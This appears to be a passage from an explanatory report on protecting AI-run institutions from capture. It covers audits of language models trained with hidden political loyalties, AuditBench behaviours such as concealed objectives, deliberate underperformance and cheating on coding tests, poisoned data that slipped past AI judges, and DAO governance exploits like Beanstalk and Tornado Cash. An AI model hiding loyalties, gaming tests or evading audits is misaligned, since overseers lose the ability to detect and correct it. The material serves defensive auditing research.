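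Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. Until Petri was given both the name and the condition, its scores for the loyal models were similar to its scores for untouched ones. When given both, it set off the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, probably because it complied with extreme requests whoever benefited. An auditor therefore can't treat one such answer as proof of secret loyalty.

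Comparing several politicians gives better evidence. When Lamerton and Roger used the five techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge, they got a positive result in 18% of attempts for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for each of four others. An auditor who knows neither the name nor the condition could in principle try every combination. With 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 20,000 conversations.

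The procurement office would have an easier search, because a hidden beneficiary is probably one of its bidders. Rescoring old bids with the names changed might expose the favouritism, but it would miss a loyalty that takes effect only in circumstances the old bids don't contain, or one that depends on something other than firm B's name.

### Reading the training data

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data than in the models. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on files of poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. They took 100 random conversations from each file and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. Their instructions to Haiku did not mention loyalty or politics.

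| Poisoned share of the file | Model showed the loyalty when it should | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These counts are tiny, and the percentages in the last column show only the share of alarms that were correct. A hundred random conversations from the first file should include about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations. That may be enough, since a developer needs only one correct alarm to start an investigation.

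However, these conversations openly encouraged violence on behalf of a politician. Examples that taught a model to add two marks to firm B's quality score would each look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a newer attack, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge even when the judge was given a full description of the attack.

Lamerton and Roger tested only one scenario, on small open models, and did not try any method that examines a model's internals. The loyalties they trained were also fragile. Even with full knowledge, Petri set off the behaviour in only 3 of 60 conversations with the models trained on diluted files. Some of the failed audits may therefore reflect a weak loyalty more than a well-hidden one. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable. That would make it more dangerous, but perhaps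 also easier to provoke in a test.

### Audits that found the hidden objective

Auditors with more access have done better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Query access alone was also not enough in a later exercise, where auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

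*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) complicates the conclusion that seeing the weights made the difference. The researchers made 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The paper calls this preference a secret loyalty, though it is closer to what Banerjee and Aarne call systematic bias. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

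The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. In this method, a second model wrote many varied openings, the target continued each as plain text, and the investigator read the results.

Tools that read or change a model's internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. A tool that pushed models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall. It often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

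These rates can't be compared with Lamerton and Roger's, because the investigator had ten guesses and some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. The model closest to having a narrow loyalty gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and the internal tools did not help. The investigator then used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the investigator the idea of comparing them with users from other companies. The investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

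Lamerton and Roger had tried a similar technique and got nothing from it until they knew which politician was involved. They used only ten hand-written prompts, so a larger and more varied set might have worked better. Their models also learned from example conversations, and in *AuditBench*, models trained this way were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour. When the conversation-trained models had also had the more thorough training against confession, audits succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average.

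The weights may still be more useful than the *AuditBench* results suggest, because the investigator often failed to follow up good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that examined the model's internals found signs of competitive programming formats, which pointed towards the cheating. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, but skilled people might have followed the clue.

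Unlike the three successful teams, the investigator in *AuditBench* also had no tool for searching the training data. Lamerton and Roger's only success without knowing the politician came from the training data too. On this limited evidence, auditors who can choose what to see should probably ask for the training data first and the weights second.

### Protecting the training

Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding the whole training process as well as testing the finished model. The developer should record where each training document came from, when, and which model wrote it, if one did. The model matters because it can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait, at least to another model built from the same base. If someone later discovers a secret loyalty, these records can help trace it.

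Insiders can falsify the records or the data unless the training system is secure. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, and a rule that more than one person must approve any change to the data. The developer can also plant documents that the filters should reject. If any get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters. Many of these precautions slow the work down, which is one reason companies don't adopt them.

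A signed hash of the approved weights protects against a swap, because the office can check that its servers are running the same file. The method is much less effective during training, when the weights change at every step. Recording enough to retrace each step would take an enormous amount of storage, and Banerjee and Aarne leave that problem open. A matching hash also doesn't show that the approved model was sound, since an executive who orders a secret loyalty can approve and sign the result.

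For this reason, somebody also has to inspect the weights. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who caught backdoored models with simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It is still unclear whether probes would catch a model that had learned to hide from them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that test models like theirs may be unusually easy to inspect, because a short round of extra training changes only a small part of a model. Banerjee and Aarne would inspect every version saved during training, not only the last. Any of these checks can miss something, so the institution also needs to monitor what the model does in use.

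The procurement office can't do most of this for a model it buys ready-made. If it pays a contractor to adapt one, it can require the contractor to hand over every training example, then have someone else read the examples and repeat the training from the original model.

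## How can control be divided so that no one can seize it?

Auditors may fail to find a secret loyalty, so an institution also has to limit what any one model, supplier or official can do alone. It can require several people to approve a change, delay the change before it takes effect, or let an outside body cancel it. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) come closest to a field test of these measures. A DAO keeps its rules and treasury in code on a blockchain and changes them by token votes. When a vote passes, the code often carries out the decision automatically.

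### How a DAO decides

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how DAOs usually make decisions. A DAO issues tokens that people can buy and sell, and each token normally carries one vote. In many DAOs, holders must assign their votes to a delegate in advance, though they can name themselves. Anyone with enough tokens can submit a proposal, with a description for people to read and code for the blockchain to run. After a set wait, the system takes a snapshot of who holds what, and voting opens, usually for several days. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and the votes reach a quorum, the minimum number for a valid result. Some DAOs then add a delay, called a timelock, before the code runs.

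Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 attacks and other incidents. In 14 of them, someone swayed a vote, or tried to, with a large holding of tokens, while nine involved faults in code. In the 26 DAOs they measured, an average of 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes, so an attacker may need only a small share to win.

### Beanstalk, Tornado Cash and Compound

Beanstalk ran a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its emergency rule let a proposal take effect immediately if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how an attacker used this rule in April 2022. The attacker submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine but contained code to empty Beanstalk's funds. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which needs no collateral because it is repaid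 within the same blockchain transaction, and used the money to buy more than 78% of the votes. In one transaction, the attacker passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. Ukraine received $250,000. CertiK puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the decisive votes, so anyone who checked the count during that time would have seen little to worry about. Beanstalk lacked a snapshot of holdings taken before voting, which would have given no votes to tokens borrowed for a few seconds. The project's leads admitted that their vote count did not resist flash loans, according to The Paypers. A delay after the vote would also have helped. The team shut off voting and paused the whole system once it learned of the attack, but by then the money had gone, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit*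 (2022).

In May 2023, an attacker took control of the voting system of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The attacker copied a proposal that voters had already accepted, but added a function that let them destroy the code and put different code at the same address. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, reports that voters overlooked the addition and approved the proposal. The replacement code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones according to The Defiant's *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover*.

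The attacker took 483,000 tokens. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that most of them sold for a total of about $890,000. The attacker then proposed to return control to the token holders, although no safeguard forced this, and the proposal passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none.

Tornado Cash had no link between the code that voters approved and the code that ran. The agent Ash had the same problem when it stored the address of a rulebook that somebody else could edit. If Tornado Cash's voters had approved a hash of the code, and the system had checked the hash before running anything, the replacement would have failed. Closer reading could also have exposed the added function. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes AI tools that flag proposals whose code differs from their description.

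In 2026, outside researchers flagged another suspicious Tornado Cash proposal because it pointed to code that nobody had verified. Its stated purpose was to set new fees. A security researcher quoted in Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn* said it would instead have replaced the address that controls $23 million of tokens with an attacker's address that began with the same 15 characters.

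A group called the Golden Boys wanted 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, from the lending service Compound for an investment scheme that the group controlled. The dispute involved no hidden code. Voters rejected the idea in May 2024 and again in July, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack*. The voting site Tally recorded 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against in the second vote (*Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024).

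The third attempt passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Supporters had gained about 564,000 votes since the previous attempt, and opponents about 55,000. Critics alleged that a small group had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market to win. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

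The money never moved. Compound had a delay between a vote and its execution, and within about two days the two sides reached a truce. Unchained reports that the Golden Boys agreed to rescind the proposal, and Tally lists it as cancelled. The delay helped only because the group was willing to bargain, since Compound had no guardian, a person or committee with the power to cancel a proposal after it passed. Delegates quickly drafted a plan to give a community committee that power.

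### Recent takeovers

In July 2026, somebody bought control of the treasury of the cryptocurrency BONK. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that one wallet acquired tokens worth about $8 million, just enough to meet the quorum alone, and voted to move more than $21 million. Only six others voted. The proposal had been open for a week and stated the transfer openly, so one observer asked whether this was "just a functioning DAO" (decentralized autonomous organization). A quorum gives little protection if it costs less to buy than the treasury is worth. A spending limit would have made the purchase less attractive. If one vote could move at most 10% of the treasury, the buyer would have spent about $8 million to gain about $2.1 million, though they could have resold the tokens.

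Control of Neutron, a blockchain that its developers were no longer actively building, cost far less. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, reports that an attacker spent $20,200 on tokens and took over two applications that held $9.5 million. The companies that run the network limited the loss to $1.8 million by manually stopping it and then stopping a connected network for about 24 hours. They also moved some of the attacker's holdings into a wallet they jointly controlled. These measures interrupted everybody else's transactions, and the same companies could in principle seize an innocent user's money.

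Warning signs can be visible years before an attacker takes control. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports that about $1 million in collateral moved after a last-minute vote in October. Data collected by Feichtinger and colleagues in March 2024 show that Hifi had no guardian and that each of three holders had enough tokens to outvote all the delegates combined.

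A delay gives outsiders a chance to notice an attack. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance says it spotted a proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). Some established projects are moving away from token voting altogether. One of them, Across Protocol, proposed in 2026 to become an ordinary company, with clearer accountability and faster decisions (Protos, *Inside DeFi 008*).

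Nobody could take over the fictional procurement office in quite this way, because a public office doesn't sell votes. But its software would also carry out approved changes automatically, and the people who approve them may be as inattentive as most token holders.

### The safeguards and their costs

The procurement office could require signatures from three of five named people before anyone edits the scoring rules or the system prompt. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.12%. That figure doesn't hold if all five owe their jobs to one minister, because they may all do what the minister wants. Three absences or lost signing keys can also stop every change, including an urgent repair.

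A delay also slows repairs. If the office discovers that its prompt undervalues quality, a two-week wait means about 40 more contracts under the wrong rule. The office may therefore want an emergency route, but Beanstalk's attacker got in through one. An emergency route is safer if it can only stop the system and cannot change the rules or pay anybody. A delay also helps only if somebody checks the proposed changes before they take effect. At Synthetify, an inactive DAO that Feichtinger and colleagues describe, an attacker submitted more than 20 pointless proposals over two months to see if anyone was watching. Nobody else voted, and the attacker then took the funds through another proposal that contained hidden code.

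The office can set a quorum for its board so that two members can't change the rules while the rest are absent. If the quorum is too high, ordinary business stalls, and opponents can defeat a proposal by not attending. If it is low, an organised group can meet it without help, as in the BONK vote.

A veto can stop a bad decision even after a majority has approved it. But anyone who profits from the current rules, such as a supplier, could then block every reform by bribing one person or committee instead of a majority. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a weaker veto that only prolongs the vote, giving other people time to respond. This makes the veto-holder less worth bribing, but it also gives less protection if the majority is corrupt.

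If an office buys its decision and review systems from different companies, it is harder for one company to hide its own mistakes. For almost four months in 2021, a bug in Tally turned some votes against a proposal into votes for it. Voters didn't notice because the details of their votes were hard to read. A second company's software could have shown them what the blockchain had recorded. But the office would have to pay for two systems and decide which one is right when their results differ.

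An independent appeal needs a panel that the procurement office neither appoints nor pays directly. If a fifth of the 4,000 losing bids led to appeals and each took five hours, the panel would need 4,000 hours a year, or more than two full-time staff. Appeals also delay contracts for honest winners. The office can lower the cost by limiting full hearings to large contracts, but then small bidders lose protection.

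Expiry dates make old powers lapse unless somebody renews them. Neutron and Synthetify both still controlled money after most people had lost interest, and an automatic shutdown date might have prompted somebody to return the money. In an office, an expiry date could end a contractor's access or an AI system's authority to award contracts. But renewal takes work and may become a formality. An important service could also stop because two factions can't agree to renew it.

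The procurement office needs a manual fallback because the power to stop the software is of little use if the office can't work without the software. It has to keep trained staff and give them practice, perhaps by having them score 50 contracts a year by hand, which reduces the savings from automation. A manager who can switch to manual scoring just by declaring an emergency can also escape the other safeguards, so the switch should need approval from outside the office.

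### Three AI reviewers are not three checks

AI reviewers are cheap, so the office might use several in place of another human approval. Suppose three models check every award and any one of them can stop it. If each has a 10% chance of missing a fraud, independently of the others, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose a shared flaw blinds all three to 5% of frauds, and they work independently on the other 95%. The probability that all three miss a fraud is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%. This is about 51 times as high. More reviewers with the same flaw barely help:

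| Number of AI reviewers | All miss, no shared flaw | All miss, 5% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

A mediocre reviewer without the flaw would help much more. If a human inspector misses 30% of frauds, including 30% of those the models miss, adding the inspector to the three models lowers the share of frauds that go undetected from 5.1% to about 1.5%.

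The 5% is an assumption, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another. Pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and more accurate models made more similar errors. Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily prevent this. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

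*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested answered incorrectly. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Newer models also tend to share wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

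On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This suggests that letting any reviewer stop an award would catch more fraud than a majority vote. But it would also stop more honest awards. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of honest awards by mistake, the office would have to re-examine about 14% of those awards, or roughly 140 contracts a year.

Exam questions are only a rough guide to how often the same fraud would fool several models. They may overstate the risk, because some wrong answers are tempting to everybody, including people. They may also understate it, because nobody designs an exam to defeat every model at once, whereas a fraudster can test a forged document on several models until it gets past them all.

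The same problem could affect AI agents that vote. *DAO-AI* (2025) simulated an agent's votes on past DAO proposals and found that they matched the outcome about 93% of the time. The simulation covered 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Such agents may make voting easier for people who would otherwise ignore it, but matching the majority is a poor test of security. An agent that matched every outcome would have approved the Tornado Cash attack. Also, if 90% of proposals pass, an agent that always votes yes will match the outcome 90% of the time.

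Such agents still seem to be rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found that only 10 of 855 projects combining AI and blockchains described agents as participants in governance. But investment firms may bring them into company votes. NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* reports that Brian Daly, an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in January 2026 that advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote their clients' shares. He added, speaking only for himself, that AI should not replace human judgment. If thousands of investors use the same model, a misleading proposal may fool them all at once.

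### Staff who refuse

People inside an institution can also stop its leaders by refusing an unlawful order or carrying it out slowly. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that automation removes this check because nobody is left to refuse. It cites South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse.

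Someone is more likely to refuse a leader's unlawful order if many people have to carry it out. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one model does all the work and has the same 2% chance of refusing, the leader succeeds 98% of the time. Real officials share fears and loyalties, so their decisions aren't independent. The leader may also replace an official who refuses, but has to find someone else to do the job, and the official who refused can tell somebody.

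The main objection to relying on officials to refuse unlawful orders is that they often obey. In Zhengzhou, staff turned protesters' health codes red when their superiors told them to. Public servants raised concerns about Robodebt for years without stopping it. Refusal may work better against an order to send soldiers into a parliament than against an unlawful formula that looks like ordinary office work.

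Officials can also defeat lawful orders by delaying them. If an elected government tries to end a corrupt purchasing practice, the staff who profit from it have a reason to work slowly. Forethought accepts that some rules for government AI may slow its adoption, and prefers safeguards that don't reduce capability much.

An institution can keep some of the protection by requiring a named official to approve its most harmful decisions, such as cutting off a benefit or excluding a firm from all future contracts. The official needs enough time to read the case, the power to refuse, and protection from dismissal for refusing. The Australian home-care assessors had no power to overrule their software.

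### AI that follows the law

If fewer people are left to refuse illegal orders, the software could refuse them instead. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. The argument draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Human agents have their own duty to obey the law, so an employer can't get around it by having someone else do the illegal work. Under the proposal, AI agents would have a similar duty.

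For example, the director of the procurement office might order the model to exclude a firm because the firm appealed last year. The order would pass the office's ordinary checks, because the signature is genuine and the director has the right to change the scoring rules, but a law-following model would refuse to apply it.

But the model has to know what the law requires. Forethought supports work on the idea and lists open questions, including which laws a model should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. In the Colombian test, even the best model got almost one question in ten wrong, and the office's model could repeat such a mistake in all 1,000 contracts.

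Existing laws may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. An AI could also obey every current law and still do damage, because some actions that are harmless when a person does them are harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, many capable agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets, because lawmakers wrote those rules for human traders.

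A government may also change the law before it gives the order. Forethought suggests the more limited requirement that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this is hard to assess. For example, a model might refuse to help close a parliament but still help a government weaken the courts through a series of lawful steps.

Robodebt raised debts that had no proper legal basis, so an AI system that checked the law competently could have refused to send the first notice. But an official withheld legal advice from an investigator, and the department could also have withheld it from the system or supplied a more convenient opinion. Whoever controls the system's legal sources and instructions can influence when it refuses.

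If the developer controls the model's instructions, a private company gains a veto over an elected government, but if the ministry controls them, it can remove an inconvenient refusal. An independent legal body could approve changes to the instructions, and the model could send doubtful cases to a human lawyer. This would slow some decisions, and anyone who wanted to capture the ministry would have a reason to capture the legal body too.

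## Why are automated decisions kept secret, and when is that justified?

Most safeguards in an AI-run institution depend on somebody being able to find out how it makes decisions. A legal body can't approve changes to a model's instructions unless it sees them, and a firm can't appeal against a weight it doesn't know about. Institutions sometimes have good reasons for withholding that information. In other cases the system is just hard to understand, and nobody is withholding anything.

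### Three sources of opacity

*How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why people can't understand systems such as spam filters and credit scores. A company or government may deliberately hide how the system works. People may lack the technical knowledge to understand what it does publish. And a machine-learning model may be hard to explain even for an expert with full access to it, because its results depend on a huge number of variables, which training has combined in ways no person would.

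The fictional procurement office could have all three problems. The manager who secretly changes the scoring weights to 50/50 is hiding how bids are scored. If the office published its scoring software, most bidders couldn't read it, though they could hire someone who can. But nobody could tell from the model's billions of parameters why a bid got 85 for quality and not 80.

Publication solves only the problem of secrecy. Readers who lack technical knowledge also need plain language or expert help, and a model too complex to understand calls for experiments on it or a simpler model. An institution may also misidentify the problem. An office that calls its AI too complex to explain may be right about the weights, but the system prompt is ordinary prose that it could easily publish.

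### Does secrecy matter if the decisions are good?

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher separates two concerns that people often confuse. "Hiddenness" is the concern that an institution collects and uses personal data covertly, which is a matter of privacy. "Opacity" is the concern that people can't understand the basis of the institution's decisions, even if they gave it all the data willingly. Danaher thinks opacity is at least as serious, because it affects whether a government has the right to impose its decisions on people.

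Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so he concludes that it threatens legitimacy. In his view, better results don't remove the threat, because legitimacy depends on procedure as well as outcomes. If only outcomes counted, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate.

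Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. He worries that citizens could end up in the same position. As well as knowing that a tax system picks out likely evaders, they need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail of the calculation.

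Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and they may be less biased than officials if their designers are careful. He treats the loss of understanding as a real drawback to weigh against such benefits, but he doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of these systems.

The main reply, made in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), is that opacity damages legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of the duties that rulers owe the public. The paper adds that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense, so critics need another reason to call rule by algorithms illegitimate.

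The two sides disagree most clearly about a secret system that makes no mistakes and violates nobody's rights, which Danaher would still object to. In practice, both sides would often want the same disclosures, because a person who can't see the rule usually can't tell whether it violated her rights. The reply's last step also matters less for existing institutions, because officials chose the procurement model, wrote its instructions and act on its scores, and they owe duties to the public whether or not the software does.

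### What each reason can justify hiding

Institutions usually give one of five reasons for secrecy. Each is a good reason to hide part of a system, but officials often use it to justify hiding the whole system.

| Reason | What it can justify hiding | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The supplier's code and training methods | Criteria and weights that the office applies |
| Security | Passwords, keys, flaws awaiting repair | The rules for deciding |
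| Personal data | Other people's records | The rule applied to those records |
| Gaming | Whom the office inspects, and signs that are cheap to fake | Requirements that are costly to fake |
| State secrets | Sources, methods and targets | Ordinary purchasing by a secret agency |

A supplier that has spent years on its software can reasonably object to showing it to competitors. But the office itself chose to give price 60% of the marks, and publishing that choice does not harm the supplier. The office can also insist that the appeal panel be allowed to examine the software in confidence, and it has the most bargaining power to do so before it signs the contract.

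Knowing the 60% doesn't help anyone break into the server either. Source code is a harder case, because an attacker can study it for flaws. A friendly expert can also find flaws and report them, so the effect of publishing the code depends partly on whether the office will fix them.

Claims of state secrecy are the hardest to test because challengers can't see what the claims cover. They are also easy to misuse, as Albanian officials allegedly did when they required security clearances for unclassified work.

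Most of these reasons justify withholding information from the public, but very few justify withholding it from a judge or a cleared inspector. An office therefore needs a much stronger argument for refusing to show its rules to anyone outside than for refusing to post them online.

### When publishing a rule helps cheats

Danaher mentions the fear that people will game algorithms as one reason governments keep them secret. Whether publishing an algorithm does any harm depends mostly on how hard it is to fake what the algorithm rewards.

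The procurement office's average contract is worth €50,000. Suppose the winner makes €5,000 in profit, each of the five bidders has a 20% chance of winning, and five extra marks would raise one bidder's chance to 40%. The marks are then worth 0.2 × €5,000 = €1,000 to that bidder.

Suppose the office gives the five marks to any bid that contains an environmental plan, which a chatbot can write for almost nothing. Once the rule is public, all five bidders will include a plan. Each will again have a 20% chance of winning, and the office will learn nothing about the environment from the marks. Keeping the rule secret would have preserved some of its value, but less than a better rule would have.

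Now suppose the marks go to firms that employ a licensed safety inspector, and the office confirms each licence with the body that issued it. Employing an inspector part-time costs €3,000 a year, and the benefit to a firm is €1,000 per bid. A firm that bids once a year won't employ an inspector for that benefit. One that bids four times a year might, because the benefit rises to €4,000, but it will then have the inspector the office wanted it to have.

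Checking makes forgery expensive. If a forged licence costs €100 and nobody checks it, publication again helps cheats. If the office catches half the forgeries and bars each firm it catches from contracts worth €10,000 to that firm, the expected cost of forging a licence rises to €100 + 0.5 × €10,000 = €5,100, and forging no longer pays.

Secret rules also leak to some firms more than others. A firm that bids fifty times a year can work out much of the rule by comparing its scores, and a well-connected firm can ask an insider. Newcomers can do neither, so secrecy may protect established suppliers more than it protects the office.

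A tax authority can reasonably keep secret the rules it uses to choose which returns to inspect, because those rules don't change what anybody owes. If it announced that it examines every deduction above €5,000, many people would claim €4,990. If it also inspected some returns at random, it could publish more of its rules, since any claim might be checked.

### Where courts have drawn the line

Courts have had to decide how much a person needs to see to challenge a decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Loomis, accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. The developer,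 Northpointe, treated COMPAS as a trade secret and would not disclose how the program weighed its factors.

Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the number of his past arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. It left the trade secret alone and allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as the score does not determine the outcome. Every report must also carry a warning:

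- The developer has kept the weighting secret.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

A judge who reads this learns that the score could be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. The trial judge in this case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, which is hard to test. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

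A month earlier, in *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas had been much less willing to accept secret scoring. Houston's schools rated teachers by how far their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher.

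The district said, much as in *Loomis*, that a score was only one factor in a dismissal. The judge did not believe this, because the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers and used the scores to define who was ineffective. He also noted that each score depended on everyone else's, so one error could affect the whole district. To verify her own score, a teacher would need the data behind all the others.

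The judge compared this to an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. A description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to retest. He thought the proper remedy when secret algorithms deny people due process was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". That would let SAS keep its algorithm secret but prevent the district from using it to dismiss people.

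This ruling allowed the claim to go forward but did not decide it. The judge rejected the teachers' other claims and accepted that a government may use a blunt tool. The parties settled that October. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as grounds for dismissal. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

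Firm A's rejection letter gives its own correct score, which might be enough under the reasoning in *Loomis*. Under the Houston reasoning, firm A would also need a way to check the calculation, including the forged score that beat its own. That would mean looking at a competitor's bid, and in Houston it would have meant looking at the records of other teachers' pupils. An independent examiner could do this in confidence, and cryptographic proofs may eventually do part of it without disclosing the records to anyone.

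European law starts from the individual's right to an explanation. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that the contract would have cost her €10 a month, and *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet explained little and claimed trade secrecy. Antunes (2025) notes that Austrian law generally limited access where trade secrets were at stake.

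The Court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the decision, but not to the algorithm itself. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that says even this would reveal a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which examines it in private and decides what she may see. The Court suggested that a company might tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. It did not think a complicated formula would count as an explanation. An applicant who learns that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment can do more with that than with a formula.

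Seven months later Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the government to release the source code of a program called BOSCO in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). BOSCO checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity company enters a customer's details, BOSCO shows a green or red flag without giving reasons, and the company has to follow it. Civio (2025), a Spanish foundation, first asked for the code in 2018. The transparency authority gave it the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two lower courts upheld that decision.

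The government argued that BOSCO was only a tool in a procedure whose outcome people could still challenge. It also cited copyright, security and the protection of personal data. A ministry official warned that attackers could find an unknown flaw in the code and use it to access tax records, or files that identify people with disabilities and victims of gender-based violence.

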